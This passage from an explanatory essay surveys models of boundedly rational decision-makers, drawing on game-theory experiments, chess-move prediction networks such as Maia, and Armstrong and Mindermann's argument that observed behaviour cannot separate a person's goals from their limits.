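In experiments, the average guess is typically between 20 and 35, and the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts about 33.5. If the average is 30, the winning number is 20, so a level-2 player who guesses 22 will beat a perfect logician who guesses 0. When the same group plays repeatedly, the average moves close to 0. Camerer and colleagues found that values of τ between 1 and 2 fit the results of nearly 100 games. In some of these games, people come close to equilibrium on the first attempt, such as when players decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them.

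A guess of 33 doesn't show that somebody can't reason further, because they may have worked out the equilibrium and expect the others not to. Some players may also suspect that the others think further than they do, which neither model allows. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) designed an experiment to identify people who believe their opponents may be rational but can't predict what those opponents will do.

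Skill at calculation doesn't seem to help much in the guessing game. The blog post *Does playing chess make you more rational?* quotes the summary of a Marburg study with more than 6,000 chess players. Grandmasters behaved much like other people, even when they played only against opponents of similar strength.

The equilibrium of the guessing game is easy to find, but finding one can be hard in other games. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but the obvious method may have to follow an exponentially long path to reach it. Theorists doubt that the PPAD-complete problems, which are the hardest in the class, have polynomial-time algorithms. A theory in which people always play equilibrium strategies may therefore require too much computation, like one in which they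 always follow optimal policies.

### Allowing for mistakes

The *centipede game* shows how one player's errors can change what the other should do. Ann and Bob take turns, and at each turn the player either stops the game or passes. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used these payoffs:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at turn 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Bob stops at turn 2 | $2 | $8 |
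| Ann stops at turn 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Bob stops at turn 4 | $8 | $32 |
| Ann stops at turn 5 | $64 | $16 |
| Bob stops at turn 6 | $32 | $128 |
| Bob passes at turn 6 | $256 | $64 |

Suppose both players care only about their own money and never make mistakes. At turn 6 Bob stops, because he prefers $128 to $64. Ann foresees this at turn 5 and stops, because she prefers $64 to $32. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so Ann stops at turn 1 and takes $4.

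But if Bob sometimes passes at turn 6, Ann may do better to pass at turn 5. She breaks even when the chance of his passing is one in seven:

1/7 × $256 + 6/7 × $32 = $64

*Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, builds such errors into both players' calculations. Both make softmax choices, and the value of each action depends on what the other player will actually do, mistakes included:

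P_Ann(a) ∝ exp(β × Q_Ann(a, P_Bob))

P_Bob(b) ∝ exp(β × Q_Bob(b, P_Ann))

In equilibrium, the players' probabilities satisfy both equations at once. As β grows without limit, they approach a Nash equilibrium.

The centipede game is simplest to analyse backwards from the last turn. At β = 0.02 per dollar, Bob passes at turn 6 about 22 per cent of the time. Passing at turn 5 is therefore worth $81 to Ann on average, compared with $64 for stopping, and she passes 58 per cent of the time. This makes passing at turn 4 worth $73 to Bob, compared with $32 for stopping. At β = 0.03, Bob passes at turn 6 only 13 per cent of the time, so passing at turn 5 is worth $61 to Ann, less than the $64 she gets by stopping.

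Level-k models replace the unreliable choices of a quantal response equilibrium with inaccurate beliefs about the other player, which can also lead Ann to pass. At level 1, she expects Bob to choose at random between stopping at turn 2, 4 or 6 and never stopping. Passing every time then earns her $74.50 on average, more than any other plan. At level 2, she expects Bob to stop at turn 6, so she stops at turn 5. She stops at turn 1 only if she is at level 6 or higher.

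### Chess players in the centipede game

Strong chess players have a lot of practice at reasoning backwards, so they can help to show whether people pass because they can't work the game out. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 per cent of chess players stopped at turn 1 when they played one another, and that every grandmaster did. Only 7.5 per cent of students stopped there, according to figures from the same study in the online lesson *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?*

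Palacios-Huerta and Volij also matched students with chess players in a laboratory. Games ended at turn 1 about ten times as often when students faced chess players as when they faced other students. Facing a chess player doesn't make a student better at backward induction, so the students must have changed their beliefs about what the opponent would do. Chess players stopped at turn 1 less often against students than against each other.

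Levitt and colleagues repeated the chess players' part of this study as closely as they could at two American tournaments in 2008, and got a very different result. Only 3.9 per cent of their 102 games ended at turn 1, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped there.

They also tested the same players' backward reasoning directly, with the game *race to 100*. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who reaches 90 can always win, because the opponent must leave a total between 91 and 99. The same reasoning applies to 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the player who moves second can always win. This strategy works against anyone, so beliefs about the opponent don't matter. In 57 per cent of games, a player took control by reaching 10 and kept it to the end.

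When players could add any number up to 10, the key totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. A player took control at the first key total in only 13 per cent of games, and in nearly two-thirds of games nobody did so before 78. About three-quarters of the players who had a chance to take control at 89 did so, but only about a fifth did at 78. This looks like a limit on planning depth, even among people who routinely plan ahead in chess.

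A limited ability to look ahead doesn't explain why the players passed in the centipede game. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of the race. Together they had ten chances to stop the centipede game at turn 1, and they passed every time. Over the whole game, they passed about as often as the players who did worst in the races. Turn 6 requires no looking ahead, yet 37 per cent of the players who reached it passed and gave up $64. One grandmaster said that his unseen opponent was his friend and that he could trust him.

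Because so many people passed, players who passed at turn 1 earned an average of $44.85, instead of the $4 they would have earned by stopping. Someone who cared only about money and predicted the others correctly would also have passed at turn 1.

Nobody has fully explained why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, since they sometimes agree on a draw in advance or arrange to share the prize money. This could explain why the players in their study passed, but not why the other group stopped. Still, it is very unlikely that only one group of grandmasters could reason back through six turns. The groups more plausibly differed in what they expected of their opponents, or in how much they cared about them. The chess results show why it matters to distinguish, as Rampal (2022) does, between players'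 ability to reason backwards and their beliefs about an opponent's ability.

Later experiments tried to separate players' beliefs from their goals. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports an experiment in which 151 people played 16 versions of the game. When the total payoff grew quickly, about 4 per cent of first movers stopped at turn 1. In one version where the total shrank with each pass, 64 per cent did. In the main estimates, a level-k model best described between 55 and 63 per cent of participants, quantal response equilibrium 27 to 29 per cent, and perfect backward induction about 10 per cent. Concern for the other player's payoff explained very little.

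Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, asked players what they preferred and what they expected, and then gave more weight to concern for the opponent. In one version, a player who passed risked losing $1 for a chance to gain $5. In 44 per cent of the decisions Healy examined, the player preferred passing whatever the opponent did next, usually because it helped the opponent so much. Selfish players correctly expected many others to pass, so they passed too. In the final round, nobody stopped before turn 4. In another version, whoever stopped took nearly all the money, which left little room for generosity. There, 68 per cent of the final games ended at turn 1.

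Asking people about their beliefs gives better evidence of them than choices alone, but even in the low-risk version, people's complete plans fitted their stated preferences and beliefs only 58 per cent of the time. The evidence still suggests that people pass mainly because of what they expect from other players and how much they care about them. Limits on players' own calculation probably matter less than the limits they expect in each other.

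### When a limit helps both players

Limits can also lead to a better result for everyone. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does.

If the players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, backward induction rules out cooperation. Both will defect in round 100, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start. They finish with 100 points each instead of the 300 they could have earned by cooperating.

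In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman studied this game as played by *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines which state comes next. A machine with only two states can cooperate until its opponent defects and then defect forever. Two of these machines playing each other will cooperate throughout and get 300 points each.

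A player could get 301 points against such a machine by defecting only in round 100, but this requires a machine that can count the rounds. While its opponent keeps cooperating, a machine with 99 states must return to an earlier state by round 100. If it cooperated in the first 99 rounds, it will therefore cooperate in the last one too. Defecting in round 99 is possible, but earns only

98 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 299 points.

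If neither player can use more than 99 states, cooperating throughout is a Nash equilibrium, but a player with one more state would have a reason to stop cooperating.

Neyman also proved that players can come close to full cooperation with machines that have far more states than the game has rounds, provided the game is long enough and the number of states doesn't exceed a fixed power of the number of rounds. Limiting the number of states makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium.

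This is a poor explanation of why people cooperate, since most people can count to 100. Many also cooperate when there is only one round, as about 30 per cent of Healy's participants did. Of the 45 who cooperated, 18 had reported preferences under which defecting was at least as good for them whatever the other player did. Neither a false belief about the other player nor a shortage of computing power easily explains their choice. Healy suggests that they valued cooperating itself, apart from its results.

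## Modelling a limited agent instead of a noisy one

A chess player who sets a trap is predicting a mistake. An observer inferring a player's goal also has to predict mistakes, because a losing move is no evidence that a player wants to lose if players who want to win are at least as likely to make it. The observer's conclusion therefore depends on which mistakes they expect.

### One losing move

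Suppose a player must choose between two moves. One keeps the game level and is worth 0. The other loses by force and is worth −1, but the loss is many moves away, and a shallow search rates the move at +0.3, perhaps because it wins a pawn first. The player makes the losing move. Beforehand, the observer thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the player wanted to lose.

Let W be the probability of this move from a player who wants to win, and L its probability from a player who wants to lose. The observer assumes that both kinds of player have the same limits and exactly opposite values. The losing move is therefore worth +1 to someone who wants to lose, but a shallow search rates it at −0.3 for them. Bayes' rule gives

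P(wants to lose | move) = 0.01 × L / (0.01 × L + 0.99 × W)

An observer who expects perfect play sets W to 0 and L to 1, and concludes that the player certainly wants to lose.

An observer who expects softmax choice on the true values, with β = 3, calculates

W = e^(−3) / (e^(−3) + 1) = 0.047

L = e^3 / (e^3 + 1) = 0.953

P = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0470) = 0.17

An observer who expects softmax choice on the shallow values, with the same β, calculates

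W = e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1) = 0.711

L = e^(−0.9) / (e^(−0.9) + 1) = 0.289

P = 0.0029 / (0.0029 + 0.7038) = 0.004

Depending on how the observer models the player, the same move puts the probability that the player wanted to lose at 100 per cent, 17 per cent or 0.4 per cent. The last figure is below the observer's initial 1 per cent because the move looks good to a player with a shallow search, and such a player who wanted to lose would usually avoid it.

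More evidence can make the disagreement worse. If the player falls into three traps of this kind, the observer who uses the true values becomes 99 per cent sure that the player wants to lose, while the one who uses the shallow values puts the chance below 0.1 per cent.

The assumption that both kinds of player have the same limits also matters. A player paid to lose might use an engine at home to find the losing move. L is then 0.953, W is still 0.711, and the probability is 1.3 per cent, so the move is almost no evidence either way.

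### Why equal noise has the wrong shape

Softmax choice on the true values makes two mistakes equally likely whenever they lose the same amount of value, however hard they are to see. A club player might go wrong in one position out of a thousand when the mistake lets the opponent take the queen on the next move, but half the time when the punishment is ten moves away. If both mistakes lower the value of the game by 1 and the two kinds of position are equally common, the player errs about 25 per cent of the time overall. The best-fitting β is about 1.1, which gives that same 25 per cent error rate for both kinds of position.

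With that β, either mistake raises the observer's estimate of the chance that the player wants to lose from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. With the player's real error rates, the lost queen should raise it to 91 per cent and the deep mistake should leave it at 1 per cent. Raising β to 6.9 gives the right estimate for the lost queen, but also makes the observer 91 per cent sure that the player made the deep mistake on purpose.

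Letting β vary from one position to the next helps, but no β can make the worse of two moves more likely than the better one. A player with a shallow search chooses the losing move 71 per cent of the time because it looks better to that player.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the problem with a maze. When an orange star and a blue star are both easy to find, the agent goes to the orange one. When the orange star is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one. Neither the rewards nor the lengths of the routes have changed, so softmax choice on the true values can't explain the switch. The behaviour makes sense if the agent can look only a few steps ahead.

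### False beliefs and temptation

Several groups have replaced some of the noise with specific kinds of error. Evans and colleagues (2016) added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their program compares many possible agents, which differ in their initial beliefs, how much they value each restaurant, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, and how noisily they choose. It uses Bayes' rule to infer which of these agents would probably have taken the observed path.

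Foreseeing a change of mind makes a big difference to the path. Suppose a doughnut shop is three steps away and a café is two steps further along the same road. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival but costs 7 one step later. A meal at the café is worth 12 one step after arrival. If a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value, then at the start the doughnut counts as

10/4 − 7/5 = 1.1

and the café as 12/7, or about 1.7. The walker sets out for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut counts as 10 − 7/2 = 6.5 and the café as only 12/4 = 3, so the walker goes in. This is a *naive* agent, which expects to go on weighing things as it does now. A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it will give in, and takes a detour around the shop. Even if the detour adds two steps, the café still counts as 12/9, or about 1.3, which is better than ending up with the doughnut.

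An observer who knows that the walker is naive can infer from the visit to the shop that the café is worth more than about 8, since otherwise the walker would have planned to stop for a doughnut, and less than 26, since otherwise the walker would have resisted.

In another experiment, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the paths in their own words, without telling them whether the walker was well informed. Some suggested the walker didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop, or had expected a closed noodle shop to be open. For both the direct path and the detour, people's three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation, which fits these paths only if the café's value lies in a fairly narrow range.

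The experiments involved no real walkers, so nobody could check the inferred preferences against true ones. Evans and colleagues instead compared their program's inferences with people's judgements, and they called finding a better standard a priority.

### Planners that stop early

Apart from their beliefs and impatience, these walkers plan well, because the program works out every route to the end. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that stop planning early. Such an agent searches for a way to its goal until it has examined a random number of positions. It then follows its partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

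The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action, and it extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end.

Modelling a limited agent saves the observer a lot of computation. Standard inverse reinforcement learning has to solve the whole problem for each goal the agent might have, which is infeasible in large problems. In a maze where agents used keys to reach one of three gems, the new algorithm averaged 0.86 seconds per step. The standard method, with softmax choice, took 154 seconds and did no better than guessing, because it couldn't solve the maze. A version of the standard method that received the agent's whole path in advance was about as accurate as the new algorithm, so much of the improvement came from needing less computation.

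The new algorithm's conclusions were also much closer to people's judgements. In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method, even with the paths supplied in advance. When five people moved through the maze themselves, the new algorithm had usually identified the right gem by the time they were three-quarters of the way to it.

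*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added slips and temporarily mistaken goals. In one of its videos, an agent uses a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem instead of collecting two other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. Viewers recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The softmax model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. In another video, an agent trying to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacks them as "paer". Viewers understood this as a misspelling, but the softmax model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Russell's observer makes a similar mistake when taking a player's failure as a sign of a different goal.

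Across 16 videos in each task, the full model's correlation with viewers' judgements was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. Alanqary and colleagues also tested models that left out either slips or bad plans. In the maze, each of these did poorly on the kind of mistake it left out. But in the word task, simpler models slightly outperformed the full one on both kinds of mistake, and softmax choice did well even when the agent had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues think this happened because the agent needed only a move or two to undo its bad plans, so they looked like slips. Noise seems to be an adequate model of small errors that people quickly correct, but a poor model of errors that last or can't be undone.

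The experimenters scripted the agents' mistakes in the videos, so these results show how people interpret mistakes, not how they make them. The results are good evidence that ordinary observers don't treat all errors as noise.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, a later paper in this line of work, describes a simpler version. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a limited search to estimate the value of each action, then applies softmax choice to the estimates:

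P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q̂(a))

Q̂(a) is the estimate that the search has reached by the time it stops. The calculation with shallow values above has the same form.

### Inferring a search budget

An observer usually doesn't know how far a person searches. Jacob and colleagues infer this *search budget* from behaviour. For each person or group, their model estimates how likely each budget b is, and combines the predictions:

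P(a) = Σ P(b) × P(a | b)

Trying every budget separately would take too long. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which have an answer ready whenever they stop. A search that looks twenty steps ahead produces the answers for one, two, five and ten steps along the way, so considering all the budgets takes little more computation than considering only the largest.

They first tried this on five simulated agents in a maze with five exits. The agents looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, and the model inferred both their budgets and the value of each exit. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' actions. The softmax model predicted 20 per cent, and its estimates of β were about the same for all five agents, so they did not reflect the only difference between the agents. But the agents had searched exactly as the model assumed,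 so this result shows only that the method works when its assumptions are right.

Modelling real behaviour in a communication game was a harder test. One player described a colour so that another could pick it out of three. A player with a budget of zero uses the obvious word, while one with a larger budget thinks about how the listener will understand it. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, the inferred budgets were sensible, with the weakest players just using the obvious word and the stronger ones sometimes thinking about the listener. But the model identified the colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for the softmax version, and did slightly worse than softmax when they grouped the games by difficulty instead.

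For chess, they used a search that examines possible continuations one position at a time, guided by a neural network that imitates human moves. With players grouped by rating, the results were:

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Imitation without search | 42.06% |
| Search with a fixed budget | 43.64% |
| Search with an inferred weight on the imitation network's suggestions | 43.77% |
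| Search with an inferred budget | 44.17% |

Inferring the budget instead of the other search parameter raised prediction accuracy by 0.40 percentage points, or four more correct predictions per thousand moves. Three-quarters of the improvement over imitation came from including any search at all.

This gain is very small, but average accuracy is a poor measure of how much the choice of model matters for inferring goals. Most moves are easy to explain, and two models can agree on 99 moves in a hundred while one treats the remaining move as a sign that the player wants to lose and the other treats it as an ordinary oversight. The inferred budgets also rose with the players' ratings, their opponents' ratings and the time allowed, as a real search budget should. The chess test doesn't show whether the model can infer goals and budgets together from human behaviour, because it assumes that every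 player wants to win.

### Forgetting

People can run short of memory as well as search. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models agents that plan well with unreliable memories. In its task, an agent starts in a corridor and can look at an object in a room at one end. It then has to go to the other end and turn towards a matching object. At every step, each of its memories of the object disappears with probability θ.

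In an ordinary POMDP, an agent's beliefs change only in response to new observations and the agent's own actions, whereas a forgetful agent can become less certain of something just because time has passed. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to act as well as they could with different values of θ. With a perfect memory, the agent looked once and went straight to the right place. At θ = 0.4, it looked at the object for longer. At θ = 0.7, it sometimes turned back to check. With no memory, it guessed without looking.

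An observer who assumed the agent had perfect memory could misread most of this behaviour. Turning back would look like indecision or a preference for the first room, and refusing to look would seem like indifference to the outcome.

To infer θ, Zhu and colleagues keep a set of possible values and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the agent still remembers. Each action raises the weight of the values that made it likely. In one example with a true value of 0.4, the program took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, which lead to similar behaviour, but it eventually converged on 0.4. The average error across all simulations was about 0.01 after 100 steps.

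A computer assistant that used these estimates learned to leave agents with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful ones where to go. A model that treated all mistakes as noise would give the assistant no reason to choose a reminder over an instruction. So far, the method has worked only on simulated agents. The program was also given the rule by which the agents forgot and had to estimate only the rate, whereas human memory is less orderly.

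### When a shorter search is the wrong limit

Chess websites have long made their programs easier to beat by limiting how far ahead the programs search. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this also makes the programs play more like people. They used 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth from 1 to 15, to predict moves by players at nine skill levels.

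The deepest version predicted players' moves best at almost every skill level, including for fairly weak players. Its accuracy peaked at 41 per cent, compared with peaks of 39 per cent at depth 1 and 35 per cent at depth 5. This is evidence against the idea that weak players are like strong ones with a shorter search, because the shallow versions should then have predicted their moves best.

A shallow engine examines every move up to its search limit and takes every piece into account, including a bishop on the other side of the board. People dismiss most moves immediately and overlook some threats that are only one move away, as the four-in-a-row players did. The engine and a person of similar strength may therefore lose equally often but in different positions. This is strong evidence against treating a human player as an engine with a short search. A search limit could still belong in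 a model that also chooses which moves to consider as people do, which may be why search helped in Jacob and colleagues' model.

### Imitating people without representing their goals

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then tried a different approach. They trained nine neural networks, called *Maia*, each on 12 million online games between players of similar skill. Maia looks at a position and predicts the move a person would make, without searching ahead and without any setting for what the person wants or how far they can see. (It also learns to predict who will win, but it doesn't use that to choose a move.)

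At its best, each version of Maia predicted more than 50 per cent of players' moves, and it was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from. Maia also predicted blunders better than the engines did. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The search in Jacob and colleagues' model keeps the final choice closer to the imitation network's suggestions, which may explain why search helped that model.

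Later models have improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network that takes the players' ratings as input, and reports a gain of almost two points on Maia's test positions. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, which also learns how long people think and when they resign. Allie searches longer in positions where people would think longer. In online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by an average of only 49 Elo points.

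In *Chessformer*, a team from the University of Toronto and Williams College presented Maia-3, the most accurate of these models so far. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared it with the others on 884,049 positions from fast online games:

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
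| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

No model could reach 100 per cent, because players with the same rating often make different moves in the same position. (Jacob and colleagues used different games and a smaller network, so their figures aren't comparable with these.)

Maia-3 is more accurate when its input includes the previous seven positions as well as the current one. A perfect player hardly needs them, since the best move depends on the current position and a few details such as the right to castle. People's earlier moves may reveal a weakness that will show up again, or a plan they are still following, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agents do.

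Models like Maia show how predictable human errors are and are the right tool for forecasting a player's next move, but they can't explain why the player made it. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. If many of the games in its training data had been thrown for money, Maia would have learned to predict the deliberate losing moves as well as the honest blunders, and its output wouldn't distinguish between them. Maia also can't be relied on to predict what people would do under new rules or with very different payoffs, whereas a model of their goals and limits at least gives a prediction.

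Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, give a reason to doubt that researchers can find the cause of an error inside the network. They studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate on average and almost equally accurate at every rating, so the network still represented the threats it failed to answer when set to play like a beginner.

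Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the proportion of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent on positions not used in the retraining. The network's internal activity evidently still contained most of the information needed to play well.

A human beginner might also see the threat but fail to use it, or might not see it at all. Maia-2 would make the same move in either case, because it learned only from players' moves. Its internal workings are therefore weak evidence about which limit caused a person's mistake.

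### Centaur

Centaur applies the same approach to psychology. Marcel Binz and his colleagues built it by fine-tuning a language model on the results of a large collection of experiments, so that it predicts what participants will choose in many different tasks. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) accept that models of this kind give limited insight into how people think, but use Centaur to improve models that explain more.

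The researchers start with a simple model of how people make a particular choice, and look for answers that Centaur predicts well and the simple model doesn't. These answers can't be pure noise, because Centaur can predict them. A second language model then rewrites the simple model to account for them, and the process repeats.

In their test, people judged which of two products was better from the opinions of four experts, who were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time when they preferred one product. Suppose the best expert approves only of product A and the other three approve only of product B. Someone who uses take-the-best chooses A, while someone who adds up the experts' reliabilities chooses B, by 2.1 to 0.9. The rewritten models often gave extra weight to the best expert, which placed them between these two strategies.

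After five rounds, the best rewritten model fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5, though the average rewritten model scored 80.7. The result is a short formula that a psychologist can read and test. An imitator like Centaur seems most useful for explaining errors when it shows how much a theory leaves unexplained. The formula describes how people weighed the experts, but it doesn't establish that they did so because they were short of time or memory.

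### Choosing a limit and checking it

Anyone modelling a limited agent has to decide which limit to include. The Stockfish results show that a plausible limit can make predictions worse, so it helps to look first at when the errors occur. If people err more when the punishment is further away, a search budget is a good candidate. If they err more the longer ago they saw something, forgetting is a better one. If they miss threats that are one move away, the model needs lapses of attention, because changing the length of the search won't help.

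The modeller must also decide what to assume and what to infer. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, point out that most earlier methods assume a perfect or nearly perfect agent and infer only what it values, so any departure from perfection has to appear as noise or an odd preference. The modeller can't infer everything either, because behaviour alone can't in general separate goals from limits. Jarrett and colleagues recommend fixing some parts of the model and learning the rest, depending on what the researcher wants to know. They also separate how an agent forms beliefs from how it acts on them. A doctor who orders few tests may be too confident in the first diagnosis or may be unwilling to put patients through more tests, and a model needs both parts to distinguish these explanations. It makes sense to fix whatever the researcher can measure independently,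 such as the time left on a player's clock.

Limits also differ between people. Maia describes a typical player at a given rating, and adjusting it to one person improves its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points. According to *Matilda* (2026), this takes at least 5,000 of that person's games, and with about 1,000 the unadjusted version is often better. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games because it starts from similar players.

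An observer's conclusion can depend on whether they model the typical player or the particular one. Suppose nine in ten players at a given level use the shallow values from the losing-move calculation and the tenth sees the true values. An observer who knows only the player's level puts the chance that the player wanted to lose at about 0.6 per cent. If the observer learns that this player sees the true values, the chance rises to 17 per cent. A sensible observer starts with a model of the group and adjusts it towards the individual as evidence comes in.

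Checking the model is harder than fitting it. Recovering the right budget or rate of forgetting from simulated agents shows that the algorithm works, but doesn't show whether the model describes people. Predicting moves that weren't used to fit the model is a better test, though a model trained to imitate people will usually do better on it. A model of limits should also predict how errors change when the limit changes, which is more demanding. A researcher could estimate players' search budgets from ten-minute games, predict how a shorter search would change their mistakes, and then check the prediction against their one-minute games. If the model includes forgetting, giving people notes should remove the errors it explains by forgetting and leave the others unchanged.

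To check the inferred goals, researchers need people whose goals they already know. They could secretly pay some players to lose and test whether the model identifies them without misclassifying the others. Records of ordinary games can't provide this test because nearly all the players were trying to win.

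## Can behaviour reveal both the goal and the limit?

A researcher who pays some players to lose knows what each player wants. An ordinary observer sees only the moves and must infer from them both what a player is trying to do and how the player falls short. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the moves alone can't determine both, however long the observer watches. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

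They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R scores what the person does, and a *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person decides, including skill, biases and limits. The person's policy π is what the planner produces from the reward function:

p(R) = π

Even an observer who knows a person's whole policy, and so can predict what they would do in every situation, still has to divide it into a planner and a reward function. Every pair that produces that policy predicts the person perfectly.

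Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. Kasparov, for example, might have wanted to win, to lose or to arrange his pieces in a pleasing pattern. Each goal fits all his games if he would have played the same moves whatever his goal.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward is a harmless one, since it leaves the best policy unchanged. Two different goals may also make a perfect agent act the same way in one environment, but the observer can then watch the agent in others. This may not help with an imperfect agent, because the observer can also explain whatever it does there by assuming an odd enough planner.

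One of the alternatives simply reverses the goal. For any planner p, define a mirrored planner −p that treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

In chess, the planner p might be a shallow search by a player who wants to win. The mirrored player wants to lose, but confuses good results with bad ones throughout the search, and so plays to win. Both players make exactly the same moves, so they fall into the same deep traps and take the same undefended queens.

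The earlier calculation about a losing move gave a clear answer only because it assumed that a player who wants to lose picks moves that look bad. A shallow player who wants to win makes the losing move 71 per cent of the time, and so does the mirrored player. If the observer initially believes there is a 1 per cent chance that the player is the mirrored one, Bayes' rule leaves that probability at 1 per cent however many moves the observer sees.

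Not knowing a person's goal limits how reliably anyone can help them. Suppose a helper must choose between a winning move and a losing one for a player whose goal is unknown. The result the player wants is worth 1 and the opposite result −1, so the wrong move scores 2 points less than the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average compared with the right move, whichever result the player wants, and any other method loses more than that under one of the two goals. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that any policy the helper follows will, under some reward function, lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

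### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. By this measure, some absurd explanations of Kasparov's games do very well:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Kasparov |
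|---|---|---|
| Follows his actual policy, whatever the rewards | Zero for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move he would actually make, 0 for any other | He wants to make exactly the moves he makes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move he would actually make, 0 for any other | He wants to avoid exactly the moves he makes |

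No pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy, because a short program can run the planner on the reward function to recover the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of the policy plus a line or two of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. The mirrored pair differs from the intended one by two minus signs, so those two are also about equally simple.

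Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the absurd ones. An accurate account of somebody's biases must give the strength of each one and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also separate mistakes from tastes, and people disagree about where the line falls. When psychologists asked about gambles that produce the certainty effect, people differed over which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

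The conjecture is less convincing for chess. The shortest program that reproduces a player's moves may well contain a search and the goal of checkmate, which would make the intended pair nearly as simple as any other. But simplicity still wouldn't single out the intended pair, because the Kasparov who wants nothing can run the same search, with the goal of checkmate built into his planner as a habit.

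The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the intended pair is one character long, but they would have to know the answer already. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as changing a sign or picking the highest number. They also argue that the problem remains if the measure of simplicity includes the program's running time.

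### Alice's call

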